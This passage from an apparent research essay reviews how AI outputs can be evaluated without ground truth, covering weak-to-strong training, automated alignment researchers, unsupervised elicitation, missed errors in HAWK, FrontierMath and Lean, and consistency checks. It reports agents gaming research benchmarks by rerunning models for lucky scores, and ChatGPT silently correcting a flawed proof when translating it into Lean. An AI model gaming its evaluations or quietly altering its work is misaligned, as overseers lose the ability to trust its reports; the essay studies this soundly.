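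The researchers had taken the common precaution of testing methods on examples from a different source. But some of the shortcuts in mathematics and programming also worked there, presumably because those examples contained the same patterns. Wen and colleagues therefore advise testing every method on held-out datasets that the agents have had no chance to optimise for.

They tested two methods that the agents had found on the chat task, allowing changes to the settings but not to the methods. The better one reached a PGR of 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking programs, where the human-tuned methods achieved about half as much. The second reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on programs. It relied heavily on the answers the student could give before any fine-tuning, which were much weaker for programming. The better method's results make it unlikely that lucky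 submissions account for most of the rise to 0.97, but two methods are too few to show how often the agents' discoveries transfer.

The researchers also tried one of the agents' ideas on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The gain was 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary for a wider audience, describes this idea as the agents' most effective method. But the technical account identifies it as the label-correction method, which had a PGR of 0.78, so the method that reached 0.97 may never have been tested on the production system. The researchers suspect that their way of eliciting the larger model's preferences was too simple. They may be right, but a supervisor with no true labels would not have known that anything had gone wrong.

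### A stricter follow-up

Later in 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner took more precautions in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Their agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, such as telling users what they want to hear. For each behaviour, the agents could optimise for three to five benchmarks, but the researchers kept another secret and used the operating system to block access to it. The agents' top-scoring method beat the untreated model on the secret benchmark for all ten behaviours. When agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over.

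An automated monitor looked for cheating in the records of 1,601 attempts, and Claude Opus 4.8 confirmed cheating in 39 of them. In most of the 39, the agent had rerun the same model in the hope of a lucky score. The count excludes any cheating that the monitor missed. Claude Opus 4.8 also powered the agents, so the agents and the final checker could share a blind spot.

One experiment came closer to the problem that weak-to-strong research is meant to address. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the trained model scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the released model, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. The task had no true labels, so the audit score served as the ground truth, and Sonnet 5 was also optimising for it. The comparison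 with the released model is therefore less impressive than it looks, and the audit score is more like a stand-in reward than like PGR.

Chen and colleagues first wrote that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decided whether a fix worked. In a revised version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), they changed this to "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations". The new wording is more accurate, since AI judges score some of the benchmarks and can make mistakes too.

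### Training with no supervisor

Unsupervised elicitation does without the weak supervisor. In the method of Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, a large model labels the examples itself and then learns from its own labels. The labels have to fit together, which means that each should be predictable from the rest and no two should contradict each other. A set of labels D receives the score

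U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D)

P(D) is the sum of the log probabilities that the model gives to the chosen labels, with each label predicted from its example and all the other labelled examples. I(D) counts contradictions, such as labelling two answers correct when one gives two as the smallest number of coins for an amount of 6 and the other gives three. α sets the balance between P(D) and I(D). Without I(D), the method could get a high score by labelling everything true, because such labels are very easy to predict.

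Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so the method starts with about eight random labels and adds or revises one at a time, fixing any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the score. Early in the search, it also keeps some that lower the score, so that it doesn't get stuck because of a poor start.

| Task | Source of the test answers | Accuracy with supplied labels | Accuracy with the model's own labels |
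|---|---|---|---|
| Checking mathematics | Answer key, with an AI check of the steps | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| Spotting common misconceptions | Answer key | 92.0% | 90.9% |
| Picking the more helpful and harmless reply | Majority vote of four people | 65.5% | 68.0% |
| Picking which of two blog posts a man wrote | Bloggers' statements about themselves | 80.5% | 79.7% |

For the third task, one person supplied the label for each example, and the model did better with its own labels than with those. But the test answers were the majority judgment of four people, so the experiment can't show the model doing better than that majority.

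In the blog task, by contrast, five people judged bloggers' gender from pairs of posts and were right about 60% of the time, while the model was right about 80% of the time. The bloggers had stated their own gender, so the researchers could score the model without finding anyone better at reading the posts. The experiment can therefore reveal errors by an evaluator that outperforms people given the same text. Some of the pairs the model got wrong may not contain enough information for anyone to get them right.

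Someone who argues that failure at the top can't be demonstrated could reply that the best available evaluator would include the bloggers' statements. As with planted errors, the evaluator would then have a record that it lacks for an ordinary anonymous post. The harder problem is that few important judgments come with such a record. For example, a programmer can't settle whether a program is safe just by saying so, the way a blogger can settle who wrote a post.

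Wen and colleagues also trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet without human labels. A reward model built on Claude 4 Opus scored it about as high on average as a version trained with human labels. As with a gold model, the experiment can't reveal the reward model's errors.

The method works only if the model already has a strong concept of the quality in question. To show this, the researchers made a set of poems in which the "better" one was always the one that mentioned the sun. The model did no better than chance because it had no way to infer this preference.

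### Doubts about the results

In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (2026), Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues found that much simpler methods came close to the same results on several of these tasks. One method asks the model for its answers, puts them into the next prompt as examples, and asks again. On the blog task, the model already scored about 75% when they simply asked it for an answer, compared with about 65% in the original paper. They aren't sure why the scores differ, but the original prompts ended with a stray space that may have lowered performance. If the higher figure is right, the model had much less hidden ability to bring out than the original comparison suggested.

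They also had trouble reproducing the original method. With the original code and settings, the accuracy of the method's labels on the blog task rose to about 65% and then fell to about 60%. On the helpfulness task it reached about 75% before falling to 46%. They decided that reporting the peaks would be unfair, because finding the peak requires true labels. The same objection applies to the stopping rule that Burns and colleagues tried.

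On the misconceptions task, the method may have used information from the true labels. According to Shrivastava and colleagues, the consistency rule grouped answers to a question together if they had the same true label. Suppose a question has four wrong answers, one of them obviously wrong. Under this rule, all four must be true or all four must be false, so recognising the obvious one is enough to label the others correctly. They think this may have raised both the original score and their own. A method can therefore appear to work without true labels when the experimenters have accidentally given it some of the information in them.

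### Harder tests without supervision

Standard tests may also be too easy in other ways. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests methods that use either no labels or labels only for a much easier task. Some of these methods read an answer from the model's internal activity instead of its written output. The researchers made the tests harder in three ways.

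Researchers added distractions that might stand out more than the truth. In one test, the model had to choose which of two solutions to a mathematics problem was correct, and the prompt included a character who agreed with one of them, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Changing the tense of a solution usually lowered accuracy by less than 2 points, probably because tense stands out less. In another test, the task was to judge whether political statements were accurate, but nearly every method sorted them by political leaning.

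They also used unbalanced training data. Developers who want to detect malicious commands will usually have mostly harmless examples. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were harmless, no method that learned from them scored above 0.75 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of harmless from malicious commands. A method trained instead on an easy labelled task scored 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one. On mathematics, though, some methods worked as well or better when every training example was wrong.

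Finally, they mixed mathematics questions with questions of political opinion that have no correct answer. A good method would be confident about the mathematics and uncertain about the opinions, but every method was about equally confident about both. No method did well on all three challenges, and combining methods helped only partly. The researchers did not test weak-to-strong training or methods that fine-tune the whole model, which might do better.

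Canavan and colleagues scored all of this with true labels, which they say would not be available for real tasks beyond human ability. They also used true labels to choose which layer of the model to read and, for some methods, which end of the scale meant "true". These choices should have helped the methods, so the failures are more convincing, but the successes would be harder to repeat without labels. The researchers warn that in real use a method could fail "silently", and people might learn of the failure only when it caused serious harm.

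### What withheld labels can support

These experiments can compare methods on tasks where true labels exist but the methods can't train on them. If one method recovers more of the gap than another on several datasets that weren't used to develop it, that is good evidence that it makes better use of weak labels on similar tasks. The comparison also helps developers who can afford true labels for only a few examples, since they can check the result on those.

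It is weaker evidence about tasks where nobody has true labels. EleutherAI concludes that even when a model generalises as its developers hope, they need a ground truth "more reliable than naive human supervision" to confirm it. Someone who trains a student on the best available evaluator's verdicts has no such ground truth. The student might correct some of the evaluator's errors or add new ones, and its disagreements with the evaluator would not show which had happened.

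Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, see the same difficulty in plans to hand AI safety research over to AI agents. Developers could train agents on research tasks that are easy to check and hope the skill carries over to tasks that aren't, but they would have to predict whether it did because they couldn't measure it directly. Bowkis and colleagues also expect agents to invent measures of progress, and give PGR as an example of such a measure. An answer key can show which method scores highest on a measure like this, but people would still have to judge whether it was the right measure.

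## Errors the best evaluators missed and later evidence exposed

Later evidence can show that the best evaluator available at the time made a mistake. For example, it may pass a program on Monday that crashes on Friday because of a bug it missed. This is a real demonstration of an error, since nobody had to plant the bug or stipulate what counts as correct. But it shows nothing directly about the mistakes that today's best evaluator may be making.

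It also matters whether anyone optimised the bad output to pass the evaluator. An evaluator with a good record on work that nobody optimised this way could do much worse on the outputs of a model trained on its verdicts.

### A signature scheme that survived two years of review

A digital signature scheme lets a browser check that a website is what it claims to be. In 2022 the US standards institute, NIST, asked cryptographers for new schemes that would withstand quantum computers. One candidate, HAWK, survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how one of the company's researchers and its model Claude Mythos Preview then found a much faster attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) reports the same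 weakness from the designers' side.

HAWK relies on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier work had proved that anyone who could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's lattice could attack the scheme, but had not settled whether finding one was feasible. The model found such a symmetry, which reduced the expected computation needed to recover a secret key in the smallest version of HAWK from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to attack, but their keys would have to be twice as long to give the security the designers expected.

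The best evaluator here was a community of specialists with a public design and plenty of time. They had all the information they needed, since the attack follows from the published design by mathematics alone, but they hadn't thought of it. Even among the copies of Claude that worked on the problem, one dismissed the key idea as infeasible before another made it work.

Confirming the attack takes less skill than finding it, because the attack can be run from start to finish. Anthropic contrasts this with a second result from the same project, an improved attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used encryption method. Nobody can run that attack, because it requires 2^105 chosen messages. The model developed it in a week, but two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct, and if they were wrong, nobody could show it by running the attack.

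Cryptographers design schemes to resist the attacks they know about, and a competition drops candidates once someone finds a serious flaw, so any flaws in the survivors are ones that reviewers have missed. This is far weaker pressure than training a model by generating millions of candidates and rewarding whichever ones pass. HAWK's designers did not optimise it against the reviewers in that way.

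HAWK had also not received final approval. It was still a candidate in a NIST competition meant to expose weaknesses before anyone depends on a scheme. In an earlier NIST competition, researchers broke a candidate called SIKE in an hour on a laptop. The HAWK case shows that experts can miss a serious weakness during two years of scrutiny, but it doesn't show that they would have declared the scheme safe.

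### Research ideas before and after the work

Experts who judge a research idea usually have to guess how the experiments will turn out. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested such guesses by having people carry out the ideas. In an earlier study, expert reviewers had scored proposals for research on language models, and had rated those from an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet higher than those from human experts. Si and colleagues randomly assigned 19 of the human ideas and 24 of the AI ideas to 43 researchers, within topics the researchers had chosen. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on each project and wrote a short paper. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers and code without knowing where the ideas came from.

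| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas on all four measures. This comparison matters because the later reviewers might have been harsher, and the overall score of the human ideas also fell. The AI ideas ended up below the human ones, but that difference was not statistically significant when each idea was counted once. The study therefore shows that the AI's advantage disappeared, but it doesn't establish whether the AI's ideas were worse.

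Reviewers of the proposals often assumed that a method would work. One wrote that the outcome was "pretty hard to predict" and that the idea's value depended entirely on the experiments. Once reviewers had results, they noticed missing comparisons, heavy computing requirements and methods that barely improved on simple alternatives.

Six AI ideas may have suffered because the researchers who carried them out replaced the proposed human evaluation with automatic scoring to save time and money. But when Si and colleagues excluded those six, the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores.

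The later verdicts are still human judgments, though better informed ones. A second panel could share the first panel's tastes, and an idea that failed in a three-month project might succeed with more work. The projects also covered only new ways of prompting language models. Nobody trained the agent on these reviewers' scores, but models like Claude 3.5 Sonnet do learn from human ratings, so a general ability to write attractive proposals may have raised the agent's scores.

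Whether the reviewers of the proposals were the best available evaluator depends on how much time is allowed. They were probably the best anyone could get in an hour, but with another hundred hours per idea, someone could have run the experiments. This makes the study a weaker example of dated failure than HAWK, where no one could have found the attack two years earlier just by carrying out a known procedure.

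### An answer key with errors in 42% of its problems

Several experiments in the earlier sections used answer keys as ground truth, but answer keys can also contain errors that expert reviewers miss. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) introduced hundreds of unpublished mathematics problems, written with more than 60 mathematicians. Experts reviewed every problem, but second reviews of a random sample found errors in about 1 in 20.

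In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems in its FrontierMath benchmark. A month later it released a new version with 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, together 42% of the original 350 (*FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, 2026).

The best evaluators in this case were the mathematicians who had approved the problems, and a more thorough audit with AI assistance exposed errors they had missed. The problem writers were trying to create problems that AI models couldn't solve, not to fool reviewers, so nobody had optimised the problems to get errors through review.

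The mistakes in the answer key caused correct answers to be marked wrong. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records an earlier correction to a problem that GPT-5 Pro and several versions of GPT-5.2 had answered correctly without receiving credit. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that when the models were rescored on the corrected problems, scores rose across the board but the rankings stayed similar. The faulty key had therefore ranked the models reasonably well but understated their performance.

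### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, a simple evaluator can sometimes check work that no person could have produced or read. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems write out a theorem and its proof in complete detail. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules. This checking doesn't require understanding the proof or being able to find one.

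Human referees cannot always certify a whole proof. Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, combined hundreds of pages of argument with extensive computer calculations. According to the Indian Express article *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*, referees spent years on the proof but could not certify all of it, so Hales looked for a way to have a computer check it.

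In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, the non-profit that develops Lean ran the code through the checker and declared "full confidence" in the proof the next day. Programmers have written versions of Lean's kernel, the program that checks proofs, in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another.

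Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in Lean that the security company found while testing an AI code-review tool. When asked for a piece of text from an impossibly distant position, a Lean function should return nothing, but the compiled version returned the whole text. Combining the two results let the company prove that an empty text was not empty. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the company could then "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines.

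This failure can also be dated, since the bug affected every stable version of Lean up to that point. The false proof used an option that trusts compiled code, so the kernel was not at fault. Lean listed that option among the proof's assumptions, where a careful user would have seen it. Lean's developers fixed part of the problem within hours and the rest within five days.

An AI system that keeps trying until Lean accepts a proof is optimising hard against Lean. If Lean's kernel is sound, this does no harm, because the system can pass only by proving the formal statement. The danger is in everything the kernel doesn't check, above all whether the formal statement matches what people meant.

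Suppose someone wants to prove that the coin program is correct, and writes the theorem "if the program returns a number other than −1, that many coins can make the amount". The largest-coin-first program satisfies this theorem. With coins of 1, 3 and 4 and an amount of 6, it returns three, and three coins can make 6 (4 + 1 + 1). Lean would rightly accept the proof, but the program would still be wrong, because two coins are enough (3 + 3) and the theorem doesn't require the smallest number.

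Critics have accused OpenAI of a similar mismatch. In October 2026, the company announced a proof that pure Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, exists, and described this as part of a Millennium Prize problem. After seeing the Lean code, Peter Woit argued in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the theorem establishes only a weak kind of existence, which the problem's official description doesn't accept without proof of further properties. If he is right, the announcement could be misleading even if the Lean proof has no errors.

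People therefore still have to judge the statement, though this is usually much less work than judging the proof. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a benchmark of 68 unsolved problems, for which Epoch AI had AI systems translate 18 of the statements into Lean. Epoch AI warns that these translations may contain errors and is looking for more experts to review them. It also assumes that Lean has undiscovered bugs, but expects it to accept false proofs only very rarely.

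A valid Lean proof also doesn't show that a written proof of the same theorem is correct. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The statement is true, but the proof factorised the expression incorrectly. They asked ChatGPT to write the same argument in Lean. It used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and Lean accepted the result. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the result might conclude that the original proof was sound.

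Bastounis and colleagues found mismatches between the written proof and the Lean version of OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow. For example, one estimate in the written paper needs four extra derivatives of a function, while the Lean version needs five and reaches its result by a different method. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

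### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with Lean proofs. OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research data and warned that results without Lean proofs might contain mistakes.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. The company also revised 14 others. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the problems, whereas Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that it found them in an internal audit.

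These withdrawals are not failures by the best available evaluator, because Lean would reject a formal proof that depended on a sign error, and the wider mathematical community had not yet reviewed the manuscripts. Three withdrawals out of 722 also do not give an error rate, because they reflect only the errors found in a day. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he also expects some of the proofs without Lean code to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

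Human review of so many papers will be slow. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist who works with Lean, looked at 30 number theory manuscripts and considered seven relevant, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Only one of the seven had a Lean proof. For the rest, the best evaluation available soon is much the same as before Lean, except that AI systems can now help with the reading.

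### From past evaluators to the present one

Dated failures suggest an argument about today's best evaluators:

1. In a given field, later evidence has repeatedly shown that the best evaluators of the time passed bad work.
2. Today's best evaluator resembles them in the ways that led to those errors.
3. So today's best evaluator is probably passing some bad work as well.

The pattern is much older than AI. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, a substance that nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light waves. Physicists gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiment and Einstein's 1905 special theory of relativity. Fitch's proof does not rule out the argument, because the conclusion is not about any particular error.

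One objection is that the argument counts only errors that surfaced. People remember experts' mistakes more than verdicts that held up, so a list of famous mistakes can make evaluators look worse than they are. The HAWK case doesn't give an error rate for cryptographic review, because that would require knowing how many schemes had passed a similar review and how many of those were secure. The objection applies less to the other two cases, because Epoch AI's figure covers its whole benchmark and Si and colleagues assigned ideas at random.

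But the count also omits errors that never surface, which makes evaluators look better than they are. If FrontierMath's error rate was already about 42% in 2024, the second reviewers noticed only about one error in eight. The comparison is rough because the benchmark changed between the two reviews, but it shows that a check by similar experts can greatly underestimate the number of errors. Even the 42% figure includes only errors that the 2026 audit could find.

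Evaluators' errors become known only when something can expose them, such as a working attack or a recalculation of the answer. A field with few known errors may therefore have excellent evaluators, or it may have no good way of finding their mistakes.

Another objection is that today's best evaluator may differ in kind from its predecessors. For example, the history of referees missing mistakes is poor evidence that Lean's kernel misses them too, because fatigue and confident prose don't affect it. That history is still good evidence that people can err when judging whether a formal statement matches what they meant.

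The objection is weaker when applied to expert review in general. The best available review of a cryptographic scheme now includes AI systems and would no longer miss the weakness in HAWK. But these systems still have to come up with the right idea and recognise its value, which one copy of Claude failed to do during the project that exposed HAWK. Earlier reviewers had also improved on their predecessors and still missed things.

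Today's evaluators could also be less reliable than the record suggests, because in none of these cases of expert review had anyone heavily optimised the work to win the reviewers' approval. Training on human feedback optimises a model's work for approval, and Bowkis and colleagues expect the remaining errors to be concentrated where reviewers are least likely to notice them. These cases therefore give good reason to think that today's expert evaluators pass some bad work, but an estimate of how much based on them could easily be too low for the work of trained models.

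### When errors can't surface safely

All of these corrections depended on a later event that could expose the error without serious harm. HAWK wasn't protecting anyone's data when the attack appeared, and a disappointing research idea took up about a hundred hours of someone's time. In a wider argument about using AI agents for safety research, Bowkis and colleagues point out that science often progresses despite poor individual judgments because later work corrects them. Such correction happens more reliably in physics, where hypotheses are easier to test, than in psychology.

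They argue that AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their developers intend, lacks safe feedback of this sort. The most important judgment is whether a new, more capable system is safe to deploy. If evaluators wrongly judge such a system safe, developers could release it before anyone discovers the mistake, and the evidence that finally exposes the mistake could be a catastrophe.

Some alignment errors surface safely. For example, developers can catch a model cheating on a coding test and learn that an earlier judgment about it was wrong. But they then have to decide what this implies about a more capable system in situations they can't safely try, and a mistake in that decision may not show up in any test.

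## Evidence of error without a stronger evaluator

Even without later evidence or a better evaluator, people can sometimes prove from the evaluators' own verdicts that there has been an error, because certain combinations of verdicts can't all be right. Such a proof shows that at least one verdict is wrong, but usually not which one. Fitch's proof doesn't rule out this kind of knowledge.

### What disagreement proves

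Suppose two evaluators each judge the same 100 programs as correct or incorrect, and they disagree on 12. Exactly one evaluator is wrong on each of those 12. Even someone who knows nothing about programming can therefore conclude that the two make at least 12 errors between them, and that one of them makes at least 6.

The evaluators could also both be wrong about any of the 88 programs they agree on, and each of those programs would add two errors, so the total could be as low as 12 or as high as 188. If they had agreed on all 100, the minimum would be zero. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) presents a formal logic based on the fact that disagreement excludes some combinations of scores, while complete agreement excludes none.

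A companion paper, *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025), uses the logic to monitor AI judges. The user sets a minimum accuracy, and an alarm goes off if no possible answer key would let every judge meet it. In the paper's example, two judges compared 25 pairs of chatbot answers and chose A, B or a tie. The first judge chose A 5 times, B 10 times and a tie 10 times. The second chose A 4 times, B 18 times and a tie 3 times.

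Suppose each judge must correctly identify at least 70% of the real wins for A, of the real wins for B and of the real ties. The second judge called only three ties, so there can be at most four real ones. That judge also chose A only four times, which allows at most five real wins for A. The first judge chose B ten times, which allows at most 14 real wins for B. These limits account for only 23 of the 25 comparisons, so whatever the correct answers are, at least one judge must fall below 70% in at least one of the three categories.

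Corrada-Emmanuel reports that the alarm would go off even with a minimum of 50%, but the paper's own counts contradict this. If the second judge is always right, the first is right about 3 of 4 wins for A, 10 of 18 wins for B and all 3 ties, so both could be above 50% in all three categories. An alarm set at 50% would therefore have missed that one of the judges was right about only 14% of the ties, as measured against the majority view of human experts.

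When the alarm goes off, it can't show which judge is wrong. It also assumes that each comparison has a correct answer. Human experts agreed on only about 80% of such comparisons, so some of the disagreement may be a matter of taste. Corrada-Emmanuel suggests treating any proposed answer key as one more judge, which could be the one at fault.

### One evaluator contradicting itself

An evaluator has also made an error if it accepts claims that can't all be true. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) uses this to test systems that people can't judge directly. Software testers had already long used a similar technique, called metamorphic testing. The tester picks several inputs whose correct answers are unknown but must be related in a known way. If the system's answers break that relation, at least one of them is wrong.

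The clearest case from Fluri and colleagues is Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any person. It scores a position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change who should win. Fluri and colleagues generated 200,000 such positions and compared Leela's scores for different orientations. The scores differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%, or about 180 positions. When two scores for equivalent positions differ by 0.5, at least one of them is off by 0.25 or more.

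These positions are rare in real games, but the researchers also found contradictions in positions that people had played. In one, Leela put Black's chance of winning at 68%, then at zero after Black made the move Leela had recommended. Giving Leela eight times as much search reduced the number of failures only three- to sevenfold. An algorithm that kept modifying positions to make the scores more inconsistent found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling did.

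The researchers ran similar checks on language models. The probability that an event will happen and the probability that it won't should add up to 100%, but GPT-4's forecasts missed this by more than 20 points for 10.9% of the questions, and GPT-3.5's did so for 52.6%. The researchers also had GPT-3.5 decide whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then made some of the criminal records better or worse. In 78 cases, the model had refused bail but granted it when the record was worse. People often disagree about who should get bail, but this check assumes only that additional crimes shouldn't help a suspect.

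### Consistency and accuracy

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to ten logical rules. It measured an inconsistency by the profit that a bettor could guarantee by exploiting it. If a forecaster gives each of two parties a 60% chance of winning the same election, a bettor could sell, for 60 cents each, one bet on each party that pays $1 if that party wins. The bettor would collect $1.20 and pay out at most $1. In tests that paired an event with its opposite, a model failed if its inconsistency was at least as large as giving the two probabilities of 50% and 60%. OpenAI's o1-mini failed more than half of these tests.

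More consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate once the outcomes were known. The correlation for the ten rules combined was between 0.49 and 0.85, depending on the questions and the measure of inconsistency. For individual rules, it ranged from −0.36 for one to 0.92 for another. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern is partly due to better models being both more consistent and more accurate.

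*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) found a relationship in the opposite direction. To measure consistency, the researchers asked ten models to produce something with a particular property and then judge whether it had that property. For example, a model might rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" was correct, then answer it. The more consistent models more often repeated medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed, even after the researchers controlled for scores on a medical exam.

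The study covered only ten models, and the relationship disappeared when the researchers compared different medical concepts within the same model. It also depended heavily on one test, which measured whether models endorsed their own incompletely reasoned answers, and some models may just be inclined to say yes. Still, a contradiction proves that there is an error, while passing every check is weak evidence that there isn't one, because an evaluator can be consistent without being accurate. An evaluator that always applies the same wrong rule never contradicts itself, and a forecaster that gives every event a 50% chance would pass several of the ten rules.

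### Can the best evaluator run the checks itself?

Anyone can run a consistency check, so a defender of premise 3 can reply that the best available evaluator already includes one. On this view, the evaluator would detect the contradiction and withdraw its verdicts before anyone could call them failures.

An evaluator that may abstain can decline to judge the outputs involved in a contradiction, and the contradiction then does not show that it was wrong. But an evaluator that always abstained would never be fooled either, and developers often have to decide whether to use an output.

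If the evaluator has to give a verdict on each program, it can't work out from the contradiction which verdict to change. Suppose it has passed two coin programs that return 41 and 42 for the same enormous amount. Nobody can work out the correct number, but there is good reason to think that one program is right and no reason to favour either. Passing both would accept one bad program, rejecting both would throw out one good program, and passing only one would produce either no errors or two, with equal probability. The expected number of errors is therefore one whichever option the evaluator chooses.

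Paleka and colleagues tried repairing inconsistent forecasts. If a model gives an event a 50% chance and its opposite a 70% chance, their method changes these to about 40% and 60%. The new numbers sum to 100%, but the better forecast might have been 50% and 50%, or 30% and 70%. When they applied the method to GPT-4o-mini, its forecasts became more consistent on the rules used for the repair, but not reliably more accurate or more consistent on other rules.

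A repair can leave a contradiction of the same kind. If a model gives 50%, 60% and 70% for three wordings of one question, averaging the first answer with the second and the second with the third gives 55% and 65%, which still disagree. So the best available evaluator can include the check, detect that it has made an error, and still be unable to remove it.

### Estimating how many errors remain

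Contradictions give a minimum number of errors. Capture-recapture is a method for estimating the total, including errors that nobody has found. Biologists use it to estimate animal populations by marking and releasing some animals, then checking how many in a second catch are marked. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, trace the method to an 1896 study of fish and apply it to any search by two people.

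Suppose two reviewers search a large program separately. One finds 40 errors, the other finds 30, and 20 of these are the same. The second reviewer found 20 of the first reviewer's 40, or half. If that reviewer finds half of all errors, the program must contain 60. The two reviewers found 50 different errors between them, so an estimated 10 remain. In general, if the reviewers find A and B errors, with C in common, then

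estimated total = A × B / C

estimated number unseen = (A − C) × (B − C) / C

Webster and Kemp derive a correction for small numbers that raises the estimate here to about 12 unseen errors, with a standard deviation of about 6. The calculation assumes that whether one reviewer finds an error doesn't affect the other's chance of finding it, and that all errors are equally easy to find.

Errors in real work vary in difficulty. Suppose a program has 50 easy errors, which each reviewer has an 80% chance of finding, and 50 hard ones, which each has a 20% chance of finding. On average, the results would be:

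| Errors | Total | Found by each reviewer | Found by both | Found by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50 | 40 | 32 | 2 |
| Hard | 50 | 10 | 2 | 32 |
| All | 100 | 50 | 34 | 34 |

The estimated total is 50 × 50 / 34, or about 74. The reviewers have found 66, so they would expect about 8 more, but 34 remain. Most of the errors both found are easy ones, which makes both reviewers look more thorough than they are.

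If the program also contained 1,000 errors that neither reviewer could notice, the estimate would stay the same, because none of the numbers in the formula would change. Likewise, comparing the lists of errors that Litvak's AI reviewers found would have given no hint of the omissions they all missed. The estimate can also be too high, because two reviewers with different specialities may find few of the same errors even if they miss very few between them.

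Software engineers have used capture-recapture in inspections since 1992, according to the review *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (2004). In *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (1997), Briand, El Emam and colleagues tested several versions of the method on documents with known defects, which software professionals at NASA had inspected. The estimates tended to be too low, especially with fewer than four inspectors. The researchers recommend using at least four inspectors and a version that allows some defects to be harder to find than others.

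Some of the known defects had been found only in later stages of development. Any that were never found would be missing from the experiment's ground truth, so the real underestimates could have been larger.

An older variant combines the method with planted errors. If testers find 40 of 50 planted errors and also 24 natural ones, they might assume they found 80% of both, which implies 30 natural errors, six of them still unfound. Briand and colleagues cite the objection that planted errors are often much easier to find. If so, the testers found less than 80% of the natural errors, and more than six remain.

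### Outputs that no evaluator can tell apart

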